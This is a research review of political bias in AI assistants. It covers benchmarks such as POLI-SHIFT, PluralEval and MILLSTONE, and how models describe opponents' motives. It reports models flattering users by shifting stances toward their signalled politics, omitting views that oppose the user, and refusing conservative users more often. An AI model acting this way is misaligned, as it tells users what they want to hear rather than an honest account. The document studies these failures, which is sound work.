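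Without the uniqueness term, the model's answers kept getting longer, because a longer list had more chances to match a reference. Adding the term stabilized their length. However, the reward does not measure validity, so it does not penalize a perspective that nobody holds, as long as that perspective differs from the others on the list.

Training a small model to cover more perspectives helps, but a large model can do about as well from an instruction alone. On the researchers' own test, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B scored 27.3 when asked for multiple perspectives and 47.2 after training, while the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked for multiple perspectives. The gain from training was smaller on an adapted version of OvertonBench, where Qwen3-8B rose from 0.34 to 0.43 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 without the training.

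The gain may have shrunk because of where the reference views came from. A language model wrote the original perspectives and people only reviewed them, so Qwen3-8B learned to cover the range of views that another model could generate. If that range lacks the specific, less common arguments that models usually omit, training towards it will not restore them. Reference views from people would be a better target, though they are expensive to collect and go out of date as debates change. The comments in *DOCKET* are one large existing source, but they cover only American federal rules and the people who choose to write to a regulator.

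## How the answer changes with the user's wording and politics

Two people can ask the same assistant about the same policy and get different accounts of it. Suppose a resident asks whether her city should end exclusionary zoning, while her neighbour asks whether it should let developers tear up single-family streets. Both questions are about the same plan, but each reveals something about the asker's politics, and the model may adjust its answer to match.

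*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ideological mimicry" for a shift in a model's stated position towards the politics signalled by the user or the question. Many kinds of changes in wording affect language models' answers, but mimicry shifts them in a particular direction. If the shifts were random, a liberal-sounding question would push models to the right about as often as to the left.

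### The POLI-SHIFT test

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built a test called POLI-SHIFT to measure this. It covers ten topics, including immigration, abortion, gun control and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, but not housing. It includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, but some topics apply in only one or two of these countries, so there are 23 combinations of topic and country. The researchers tested ten models. Seven are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the three closed models are GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

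They took neutral questions from national election surveys as a baseline and compared them with three treatments:

- **Contested terms.** Two versions of a question differ only in words that opposing sides use. One asks about British military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after Russia's "unprovoked invasion", and the other about aid to "the Kiev regime" after a "special military operation".
- **Loaded premises.** The prompt contains a claim that one side makes, for example that immigration depresses wages.
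- **User biographies.** The survey question stays the same, but a short description of the user comes before it.

For terms and premises, the models answered both on a five-point scale and in up to 50 words of free text. Three of the ten models also served as graders and scored the free text on the same scale, without knowing which model had written it. The measure of mimicry is

*F* = (mean score with pro-side wording) − (mean score with anti-side wording)

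where "pro" is the researchers' label for one side of each issue. If *F* is positive, the model moved towards the side that the wording signalled. Averaged over all ten models and both formats, *F* was 0.74 points for contested terms and 1.14 for premises. The scale runs from 1 to 5, so the premise effect is more than a quarter of its whole length.

| Model | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, free text | Premises, multiple choice | Premises, free text |
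|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven open-weight models | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.79 |

### Contested terms

The researchers also counted the pairs in which the two answers fell on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint, because an average shift does not show whether a model changed sides. Changing the terms reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. GPT-6 Luna accounts for most of the closed models' figure. It switched sides in 20.9% of its multiple-choice pairs, while Claude and Gemini did so in at most 0.9%.

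Reversals were rarer in free text, at 9.8% for open-weight models and 1.2% for closed ones. Free text is closer to ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot to rate a statement from 1 to 5. But the rates depend on the grader, and the most sensitive of the three, used alone, would have given 20.5% and 11.3%. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversals under any of the graders, because hardly any pairs reversed in the direction opposite to the wording.

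The paired terms are not exact synonyms. "Unprovoked invasion" makes a claim about who started the war, and "special military operation" avoids it, so a model may be responding to the claim as well as to the political association. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept this and describe their result as sensitivity to loaded wording. The effect was largest for Gaza (1.10 points) and smallest for immigration (0.28), and it barely differed between the three countries.

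### Why the premise result is harder to interpret

The premise effect is larger than the terminology effect, but it is weaker evidence that a model changed its position. Both versions of a terminology question are about the same policy, so a model with a consistent position should answer them the same way. The premise statements make different claims, such as that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration lowers wages and takes jobs from Americans. An economist could consistently agree with parts of both, but the scoring would count this as a shift because it treats agreement with the first as pro-immigration and with the second as anti-immigration.

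The arithmetic makes the problem clearer. The open-weight models' average agreement was 4.29 for pro-side statements and 2.47 for anti-side ones. The researchers reversed the second number to put both on one political scale, which gives 6 − 2.47 = 3.53, and the effect is 4.29 − 3.53 = 0.76. In general, if *P* is agreement with the pro-side statements and *A* is agreement with the anti-side ones,

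*F* = *P* − (6 − *A*) = *P* + *A* − 6

A tendency to agree with statements in general would therefore produce a positive result whatever the model's politics, and earlier research has found this tendency in language models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues checked how often the open-weight models agreed with both sets of statements. They did so in 19.9% of the combinations of topic and country, and those combinations accounted for 38% of the effect. So outright agreement with both sides isn't the main cause, though a model that disagrees too mildly would also raise *F*.

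In free text, the premise becomes part of the question, as in "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that explains the mechanism has answered the question but hasn't necessarily endorsed the claim, so the answer is ambiguous evidence of the model's position. The effect on the reader matters more, because they may get one side's explanation without learning that the other side disputes the premise. In the clearest example, changing the terms hardly affected Gemini, but adding a premise to the question moved its free-text answers by 1.79 points. A company could therefore make its model robust to partisan vocabulary and still leave it likely to go along with a leading question.

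### What the assistant knows about the user

For the biographies, the researchers combined five attributes (ideology, race, gender, age and education) into 2,700 profiles. Stated ideology had by far the largest effect. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models, 0.61 for Claude and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. After accounting for the other factors, ideology explained 10% to 37% of the remaining variation in a model's answers, and no other attribute explained more than 2%. A chatbot will probably not slant its answer much if the resident mentions only her age and education, but it might if she says she is a conservative.

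The design may exaggerate the effect. Each biography was in the first person ("I am...") and came right before a survey question, so a model could have interpreted the task as answering the survey on that person's behalf.

Missing answers are another difficulty. The researchers left Gemini out of this part because 41% of its biography prompts produced no usable rating, even after repeated attempts. Most of these replies gave an overview of the issue without a number. Google says it wants roughly this kind of reply from Gemini, so the analysis excluded some of the replies that best fit the company's policy. Claude refused 25.5% of the prompts from conservative users at the first attempt, compared with 16.2% of those from liberal users and 11.9% of those from users described as neutral.

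Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a user's profile and stated opinion, separately and together, in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave 13 models short news items on 450 policy dilemmas, each with evidence for both sides, and asked for an analysis of up to 200 words. Some prompts added a profile of the user based on the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters, some added a first-person opinion, and others added both or neither.

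How far a model shifted toward a user's opinions did not predict how far it shifted in response to a user's profile. A developer who trains a model to resist users' opinions therefore cannot assume that it will also disregard a stored profile. When a prompt contained both an opinion and a profile, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. In the five models that Fu and colleagues gave a political persona, the persona changed the model's starting position but did little to weaken the effect of the user's signals.

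Users can also reveal their politics without labeling themselves. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) showed models four political questions with answers typical of the left or the right, then asked them a new one. Larger and newer models answered the new question with the same leaning, especially on economic subjects, while small and older models did so unreliably. More advanced models may therefore mimic users more easily, since a model that reads context well can also infer which answer the user expects. The evidence is limited, though, because the examples showed the models how to answer, so the models were partly following instructions. Most of the models also changed their answers in unexpected ways when the researchers reworded the questions to mean the opposite.

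All of these tests put political signals directly into the prompt, but most of what a chatbot stores about someone has nothing to do with politics. That may be why the Princeton study of ChatGPT users' own accounts found such a small shift when memory was on. However, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bisbee and colleagues in which models adjusted their agreement and confidence in most conversations, based on the ideology they inferred. Both results may be right, since an adjustment can be frequent but slight.

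### Whether the opposing arguments disappear

POLI-SHIFT measures the position an answer takes but not which arguments it contains. An answer could lean towards the user and still explain the other side well. PluralEval comes closer to measuring which arguments an answer leaves out. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the claims people made in about 1,200 Reddit threads from forums on politics, economics and personal disputes.

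The researchers asked each model to list possible opinions on a question, sometimes after telling it what the user believed. To measure coverage, a program split the comments in a thread into single opinions, grouped those that made the same point, and summarized each group. A language model then checked which of these summaries each answer expressed. Coverage fell systematically when the model was told the user's belief, and the views it dropped were mainly those opposed to the user's.

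This finding is more troubling than a shift in stance because someone who asks for ten different opinions clearly wants to hear from more than one side. If the resident asked for the range of views on apartments and mentioned in passing that she supports them, she could get fewer of her neighbours' objections than if she hadn't mentioned her view.

A stated belief also affected how the models judged the popularity of opinions. In one check, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions from the same thread about a personal dispute. It was right 77.4% of the time when the user's belief was unknown and 71.2% when the prompt revealed it. Guessing would be right half the time, so the model lost nearly a quarter of its advantage over chance. On a policy question, a similar error could give a user a false idea of how many people agree with them.

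These results have two main weaknesses. First, the language model that matched answers to opinions agreed with human raters on 80% of a sample of 100 pairs, and it mostly erred by crediting answers with opinions that were merely on the same topic. True coverage is therefore probably lower than measured. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency affects all models alike and leaves the comparisons intact, which is plausible. Second, the opinions come from Reddit, whose users are not typical of the public. Wu and Bodhwani consider a benchmark drawn from one platform useful as long as it identifies the population it represents. By that standard, PluralEval shows that models leave out opinions held by Reddit users, but it doesn't test how they treat the views of people who never post there.

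### When the prompt contains arguments

Users also paste articles into chatbots, and assistants with web search retrieve arguments themselves. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how much such arguments change a model's position when the question itself is neutral. The study used 107 disputes and about 1,000 arguments from the website ProCon. Nine models had to choose between two positions, first without any arguments and then with arguments that were all on one side, split three to one, or evenly split.

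The arguments a model was given often determined its answer. Asked whether to take down historic statues, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always judged the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 US health insurance law) negatively when given only criticism of it, but adding one argument in the law's favour cut the negative judgements to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

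Triedman and Shmatikov combined these movements into a score for what they call open-mindedness:

score = 100 × Σ (*w* × |*p* − *p*₀|) ÷ 9

Here *p*₀ is the share of answers on the "pro" side without arguments, and *p* is the share with a given mix. The weight *w* is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one mix and 3 for a balanced one. The sum includes only mixes that reverse the model's most common answer. If the "pro" share falls from 67% to 14% under a three-to-one mix, that mix adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum. On the full set of disputes, the five models tested scored between 5 and 7 out of 100, partly because mixes that don't reverse the answer add nothing.

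In the same test, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time when the prompt contained no arguments, but it never declined when the prompt included them, even if they were balanced. A user who pasted in an opinion column could therefore get a verdict where someone who asked only the question would usually get a refusal. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test's forced choice did not allow two-sided answers, so the figures may not describe current assistants.

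An assistant can reasonably change its answer in response to an argument, but *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a user supplies new information, a reasonable change of mind is hard to distinguish from flattery. One way to tell them apart is to check whether an argument sways the model equally regardless of who makes it and when. Kim and Khashabi, in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to endorse a user's counterargument when it came as a follow-up in the conversation than when they judged the competing arguments side by side, even though the order of the conversation doesn't make an argument better.

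The politics of the person making the argument may matter too. Elbouanani and colleagues ran nearly 150,000 conversations in which simulated users tried to persuade four open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Some users argued for the same position from different political outlooks. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state. When users defended a conservative position, the models accepted left-wing users' arguments 37.0% of the time by the fifth turn, compared with 10.8% for radical-right users. The users' reasons differed as well as their politics, so the left-wing users' reasons may have been more persuasive to the models.

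Mimicry is therefore not symmetrical, at least in these models. POLI-SHIFT found a similar pattern, in which pro-side wording moved answers 0.74 points from those to the neutral survey questions and anti-side wording moved them only 0.23. Liberal biographies favoured the pro side. OpenAI likewise found the most bias on strongly charged liberal prompts. If this holds for current chatbots, left-leaning users will tend to get agreement while right-leaning users get more resistance, so left-leaning users will be less likely to hear the opposing case.

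Further training can change the imbalance. After Elbouanani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model further on political articles from Wikipedia, it was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing ones. After training on matching articles from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written rival to Wikipedia, it was 1.2 points more likely to accept arguments from right-wing users.

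### Whether adapting to the user is helpful

Assistants have good reason to adapt their answers to the user to some extent. A tenant who asks about a zoning plan needs to know what happens to her lease, while a landlord needs different details. Someone who thinks in terms of property rights may follow an argument better if the assistant uses those terms. Correcting every loaded word would be tiresome, and deciding which word was neutral would often require the assistant to take a side.

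These arguments justify changing an answer's examples, vocabulary and order, but not leaving out reasons the user would want to know about. One POLI-SHIFT question was whether the United States should give military assistance to Israel. A user's liberal politics are not evidence about whether that is a good policy, so they give the model no reason to change its judgement. The arguments are weakest for PluralEval, where the user had asked for a range of opinions and the model narrowed it.

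The main worry is that the people who know least about the opposing case are the most likely to get an answer that omits it. Someone who has heard only one side is more likely to use its terms and take its premises for granted, and the assistant's mimicry of that wording makes the answer more one-sided, whereas a person familiar with both sides can ask a neutral question and will probably get a fairly balanced answer.

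This worry can be overstated, because loaded language is an imperfect sign of ignorance. A campaigner who says "exclusionary zoning" may know her opponents' arguments well. And for the three closed models, changing the terms moved free-text answers by only about 0.3 points and rarely reversed them. For people who use the major chatbots, asking a leading question or declaring an ideology is a bigger risk than using a partisan word.

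All these measurements describe what models write. The biographies in POLI-SHIFT were synthetic, and nobody in MILLSTONE read the answers to learn about an issue. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues warn that adaptive answers could reinforce existing divisions, but they did not test any effect on users or compare chatbots with social media. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether an answer that leans towards its reader changes the reader's mind.

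Developers could try to make their models consistent. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains 115,000 pairs of prompts that frame opposite sides of public controversies, and rests on the principle that a well-aligned model should express similar views however the user frames the issue. Consistency would prevent mimicry but, like uniform neutrality, it does not guarantee a two-sided answer. A better test for the zoning question would give the model both the resident's version and her neighbour's, then check whether each answer includes the strongest arguments against the view the user seems to hold. An assistant could pass this test and still adapt to the user by answering in her terms and adding a sentence or two on what her opponents would dispute.

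## How assistants explain why opponents hold their views

An answer can list the opposing arguments and still give the reader a reason to ignore them. If someone asks a chatbot why many people want less immigration, it could say that these people believe newcomers compete with low-paid workers for jobs and homes. It could also say that they fear change. The reader can check whether newcomers compete for jobs and homes, but the claim about fear is about the people who hold the view. Even if it is true of some of them, it doesn't help the reader decide whether immigration should fall.

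### When a motive is evidence

Assistants usually explain opponents' views by citing self-interest, prejudice, ignorance or fear. These explanations let a reader distrust, condemn, educate or reassure opponents without asking whether they are right.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of slanted writing, defines "projection bias" as attributing thoughts, motives or intentions to others "without sufficient evidence or direct statements". This definition does not cover documented motives, such as a campaign group's funding, which help readers judge claims they cannot check. Some disputes are about motive, such as whether legislators redrew a district to weaken a minority's vote. Anyone looking for a compromise also needs to know what the other side wants. A rebate might win over opponents of a carbon tax who dislike its cost to rural drivers, but it will not win over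 those who distrust the government with the money.

In most other cases, citing an opponent's motive takes the place of answering the argument. One check is to imagine the same argument coming from someone with nothing to gain. If a steelmaker says a tariff will save 2,000 jobs, its profits are a reason to check the figure, but the figure would be just as right or wrong if a retired economist had produced it. It also helps to look for a similar interest on the other side. Companies that import steel gain from low tariffs, so an account that mentions only the steelmaker's profits is one-sided even if it is accurate.

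Disagreement can be explained without blaming anyone. *Why do scientists disagree?*, a study of how people explain scientific disputes, separates explanations that blame the scientists, such as interests or incompetence, from those that point to complexity and uncertainty in the world. *Political polarization* adds that opponents may disagree simply because they know different things. People who assume that everyone has seen the same information tend to conclude that those who disagree are selfish, ideological or irrational. A chatbot encourages the same conclusion when it explains a disagreement by describing the people involved and leaves out the state of the evidence.

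### What people assume about their opponents

Language models learn from human writing, so human habits are a sensible baseline. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked members of opposing groups how much each side in the conflict was motivated by love of its own group and how much by hatred of the other. The table shows their average ratings, which are comparable only within a row because the American survey used different questions.

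| Who gave the ratings | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 US Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Each group attributed its own actions more to love than to hate, and its opponents' actions more to hate than to love. Waytz and colleagues report in their supplement that this pattern did not differ between Democrats and Republicans. The ratings don't show who is right. Americans rated their own party's hatred at 3.63 and the other party's at 4.56, so at least one of these figures is wrong, but people may underrate their own side's hatred as well as overrate the other's.

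In another experiment, with 331 Democrats and Republicans, the researchers offered some participants money for rating the other party accurately. Without the offer, participants rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. With it, the hate rating fell to 4.35 and the love rating rose to 4.70, putting love above hate. Some of the hostility in the unpaid ratings therefore probably came from loyalty or habit that people could set aside. Participants may also have taken the offer as a hint to give a kinder answer.

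*The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025) found the same pattern in two new samples of 635 and 641 partisans, and again three months later among 500 people from the second sample. The effect was large each time. People who felt more threatened by the other party rated its motives worse, but rated their own party's no differently. The study does not establish whether feeling threatened causes this suspicion or results from it.

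These experiments were about why parties engage in conflict, which is not quite the same as why a person supports a policy. A 2005 study by Reeder and colleagues came closer to the second question. According to the abstract quoted in the blog post *Are people who disagree with you inherently evil?*, opponents of a war attributed more selfish motives to those behind it than its supporters did. They found a similar bias in judgements of ordinary citizens' motives, and on abortion and gay marriage, but mostly among people highly involved in the issue. Such people probably also write a large share of the political text on the internet, so a model trained on that text may learn their habits more than the average citizen's.

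Accusations of ignorance seem to be even more common than accusations of malice. In *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022) had 481 Americans rate liberals and conservatives on a seven-point scale. Participants gave the opposing group an average of 4.44 for unintelligence and 3.67 for immorality, and their own group 2.75 and 2.46. Liberals and conservatives did not differ in this. The result depends on the question, since an earlier Pew poll found more people calling the other party immoral than unintelligent. The study is still a useful warning about chatbots, because a model trained to be polite will hardly ever call anyone evil but could easily write that opponents "may not be aware of the research".

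People also overestimate how extreme their opponents are. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, asked students about the likely effects of restricting abortion. Of the students strongly against abortion rights, 82% agreed that more women would die from illegal abortions. Supporters of abortion rights guessed that only 25% of these opponents would agree, and the opponents themselves guessed that only 41% of their own side would. Both sides had assumed that people reject facts that are awkward for their position. Each side also thought that political orientation had influenced its opponents' views on abortion more than its own.

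In a second study, students judged a racially charged killing in New York. Liberals and conservatives differed by 9 points on a 100-point scale, but liberals guessed a gap of 37 points, conservatives 36, and politically neutral students 41. The groups were small (23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 neutrals, all at Stanford), but the neutral students' error suggests that having no side is not enough to prevent exaggeration. A chatbot trained to take no position could still misdescribe people who do.

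People also misjudge how hostile the other side is. In *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020) surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and another 2,707 volunteers about how each party sees the other. At least 70% of each party overestimated how much the other side disliked and dehumanised them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*. Emile Bruneau, the senior researcher, said both parties think the hostility is more than twice its actual level.

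### How a distinctive trait becomes a stereotype

Some errors about opponents are too large to come from hostility alone. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites a survey in which people guessed that 38% of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year (the real figure is 2.2%) and that 32% of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual (the real figure is 6%). Both guesses treat a trait that people associate more with one party as common in that party, and neither is necessarily an insult.

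Psychologists explain this with the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a trait to be typical of a group because it distinguishes that group from another. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, applied the idea to language models. In their notation, the representativeness of an attribute *a* for a group *X⁺*, compared with a group *X⁻*, is

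*R* = *P*(*a* | *X⁺*) ÷ *P*(*a* | *X⁻*)

*R* is the share of the first group that has the attribute divided by the share of the second group that has it. About 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide, so *R* is above 5. Red hair therefore seems typically Irish, even though about nine in ten Irish people don't have it.

Beliefs work the same way. Suppose 20% of one party's supporters want to abolish the central bank, compared with 5% of the other's. *R* is 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4, so the belief is four times as common in the first party, but 80% of that party's supporters don't hold it. If the two parties are the same size, 20 of every 25 people with this belief (80%) belong to the first party, and it is easy to confuse that figure with the 20% of the party who hold the belief. A belief held by 60% of the first party and 50% of the second is three times as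 common in the first party as the belief about the central bank, but its *R* is only 1.2, so a stereotype will probably leave it out.

Jeoung and colleagues compared six models with a long-running US election survey. One question has a scale from 1 (a government health insurance plan) to 7 (private insurance). Respondents placed themselves on the scale, and both respondents and models said where each party stood. If *E* is the average position that party members reported, the model's estimate for Republicans fits the equation

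estimate = (1 + *γ*) × *E*(Republicans) − *γ* × *E*(Democrats)

This is the same as adding *γ* times the gap between the parties to the Republicans' real average. A *γ* of zero would mean no exaggeration. If Republicans average 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, GPT-4's *γ* of 0.89 puts the Republican Party at 5.39, while the human respondents' *γ* of 0.44 puts it at 4.94. The researchers call a positive *γ* a "kernel of truth" because the stereotype exaggerates a real difference.

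They also measured how far each model exaggerated the most distinctive answer, *a\**:

*κ* = [model's *P*(*a\** | Republicans) ÷ model's *P*(*a\** | Democrats)] ÷ actual *P*(*a\** | Republicans)

A high *κ* means that the model treats an answer as distinctively Republican even though few Republicans give it. The researchers then tried three remedies. They warned the model about the heuristic, asked it to give reasons, or had it revise its first answer after reading the warning.

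| Model | *γ* | *κ*, no remedy | *κ*, warning | *κ*, reasons | *κ*, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | 17.8 | – | – | – |

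All six models exaggerated the difference between the parties more than people did. The remedies reduced *κ* sharply in the four models where it was high, but the warning raised it in Llama 3 8B. The two models with low *κ* scores were also the newest, and both scored below the 17.8 that the researchers calculated from respondents' own positions. Current assistants may therefore exaggerate less than GPT-4 did. The values of *γ* varied widely from question to question.

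A second survey covered moral values, which are closer to the reasons behind people's views because people argue from them. Five of the six models again had a positive *γ*, though Llama 2's was close to zero. The models tended to overstate how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority.

The comparison with party members is imperfect because members placed themselves, whereas the models placed "the Republican Party", which could mean its leaders or its platform. Those may be further from the centre than the average voter, in which case part of *γ* reflects a real difference rather than an error. The comparison between models and people is safer because both placed the party.

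None of this evidence measures motives, and extending it from positions to motives is plausible but untested. Prejudice against foreigners may well be more common among people who want less immigration than among those who want more. But even if it were four times as common, it could still influence only one in five of the people who want less. A model that favours distinctive traits over common ones would mention prejudice too readily and overlook a concern about public services that both sides share.

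### Models in the role of partisans

Researchers can also study what models have learned about political hostility by having them answer surveys as if they were Democrats or Republicans. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, did this mostly with base models, which have not been trained to act as chatbots. They gave some simulated people only a list of attributes, such as age and party, and gave others a life story in the form of a long interview.

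One survey asked people to rate both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The gap between how a party's members and its opponents rated it was 1.63 for Democrats and 1.61 for Republicans. When Mistral-Small simulated partisans, the gaps were 0.05 and 0.12 using a list of attributes, and about 1.0 and 1.1 using life stories. No combination of model and method reached the human figures, so the simulated partisans were less hostile than real ones.

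The models did worse on what each side thinks the other side feels. Republicans actually overestimated their opponents' hostility by 1.18. Given a list of attributes, Qwen2-72B produced an overestimate of 4.45, almost four times as large, while Llama 3.1 70B produced a gap of −0.77, an underestimate. A simulation using GPT-4o got the average hostility roughly right but made people on the same side far too similar. Models don't always exaggerate hostility, but their accounts of it are unreliable.

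Kang and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that a model given a demographic label tends to answer the way outsiders talk about that group. An ideological Turing test would show whether the same happens with political labels. If it does, a user who asks how conservatives see an issue could get the liberal account of conservatives, and a user who asks about liberals could get the conservative account.

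Older studies looked at how an assigned identity changes a model's own answers. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate six Republican and six Democratic value statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

| Identity in the prompt | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 |
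| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 |

Answering as a Republican, the model moved 2.43 points towards Republican statements and 2.97 points away from Democratic ones. Answering as a Democrat, it moved 0.41 points towards Democratic statements and about 1.0 away from Republican ones. The researchers concluded that rejection of the other side was at least as strong as support for one's own. However, the scale left unequal room to move. Agreement with Democratic statements started at 2.43 and could rise by only 0.57. As a share of the available room, the shifts towards its own side and away from the other were 54% and 55% for the Republican role, and 72% and 69% for the Democratic role. Measured this way, most of the apparent extra hostility disappears.

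*I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of ChatGPT, found that giving the model a Democratic identity lowered its agreement with conservative statements from −1.52 to −2.29 but did not significantly change its agreement with liberal ones. The same limit on the scale may explain part of that result. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They also measured agreement with statements, and a model can reject a view without assigning a bad motive to the people who hold it.

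### The motives models assign

No published audit appears to have examined the motives that assistants assign to people on different sides of a policy dispute. Audits of political bias usually measure which statements a model agrees with. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reproduced three of the main instruments on six models, including 62 items from the Political Compass Test and 1,540 from Pew surveys. The 30,990 responses in its experiment show what models endorse and how this changes with the person asking, but not how a model would explain why the other side holds its views.

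The closest evidence comes from outside politics. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) studied how models interpret a colleague's behaviour. Models rated self-interest and intent to harm lower than people did, and duty and concern for others higher. The researchers also estimated these ratings from internal model activity. For the two bad motives, the written ratings matched the internal ones, so they did not conceal a harsher internal rating. For the two good motives, the written ratings were higher than the internal ones.

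*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that in four of five models, the link between seeing someone as competitive and judging their character differed from the link in people. A model can therefore give a human-sounding judgement of someone's character while connecting it to motives differently than people do.

If this charity extends to politics, chatbots will more often excuse opponents than malign them, contrary to the usual fear. That would not necessarily be an error. *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* reports experiments with 323 and 967 participants on how people attribute motives. In the smaller one, participants expected fictional characters to act on their worst motive, so human ratings are a poor standard of accuracy. But the charity may not extend to politics, because a model may have learned harsher descriptions of partisans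 than of office workers.

Wu and Shi found that in free text the model rarely attributed a bad motive to the colleague unprompted, but readily did so when the scenario supplied a reason. This finding bears directly on political questions because many of them also supply a reason.

### Questions that presuppose a motive

When OpenAI published its evaluation of political bias, it included sample prompts in which the user has already decided what drives the other side.

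| Words in the prompt | OpenAI's label | What the words presuppose |
|---|---|---|
| "weaponize 'family values' as cover" | Liberal, charged | Conservatives don't believe the reason they give |
| "racist border militarization" | Liberal, charged | Racism explains the policy |
| "Our country is being invaded" | Conservative, charged | Migrants come with hostile intent |
| "brainwashed to believe that children are a curse" | Conservative, charged | Young women did not reach their view by thinking |
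| "Why are conservatives opposed to immigrants" | Liberal, neutral | Conservatives object to the people, not to a policy |

The last prompt has no angry words, and OpenAI classifies it as neutral in tone, but many conservatives would dispute its premise, saying that they oppose illegal entry and have nothing against immigrants. If a chatbot answers any of these questions directly, it accepts the question's premise. For example, explaining why conservatives use family values as cover implies that they do.

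OpenAI's five kinds of bias only indirectly cover false claims about the motives of people outside the conversation. A reply that repeats a user's accusation could count as escalating the user's stance, and one that scolds the user could count as invalidating it. The model may disagree on facts, so it can question the premise. But a calm reply to a neutral question could call one side fearful and the other principled, and a grader could penalise it only as uneven coverage.

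A fair reply to the question about family values would begin with the reasons that conservatives give. Many who oppose abortion believe that it kills a human being, which is enough to explain their position without a hidden aim. The reply could add that a particular politician may use the phrase cynically, but that showing this requires evidence about that politician. After a sentence or two of this correction, it should turn to the user's real complaint, that the laws take away rights women ought to have. Critics can make that case in full even if every supporter of the laws is sincere.

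The reply to the question about "brainwashed" young women should follow the same pattern. It could list the reasons women give for not having children, such as cost, work or not wanting them, and then discuss whether media and schools influence those choices. Swapping the sides like this is an easy way to test a model. If its replies question the premise for one side and accept it for the other, the model is treating their motives unequally.

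*SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' written rules, reproduces a good and a bad example answer to "Why do some people oppose immigration?" The bad answer calls opponents xenophobic bigots, while the good one lists concerns about jobs, public services, security, culture and the pace of integration, and notes that some people object only to illegal immigration.

The good answer is clearly better, but it has two faults. It describes what people "worry" about and gives few of their arguments. Instead of "Some worry about job competition," it could say "some argue that new arrivals lower wages for workers without a degree," which is a claim readers can test. It also leaves out prejudice. Some opponents of immigration are prejudiced, and a user who asks why people hold a view is asking about motives as well as arguments. If good surveys show how common prejudice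 is among opponents, the answer should give the percentages who are and aren't prejudiced, and the same figures for supporters. Without such evidence, it should say that prejudice motivates some opponents but that it's unclear how many.

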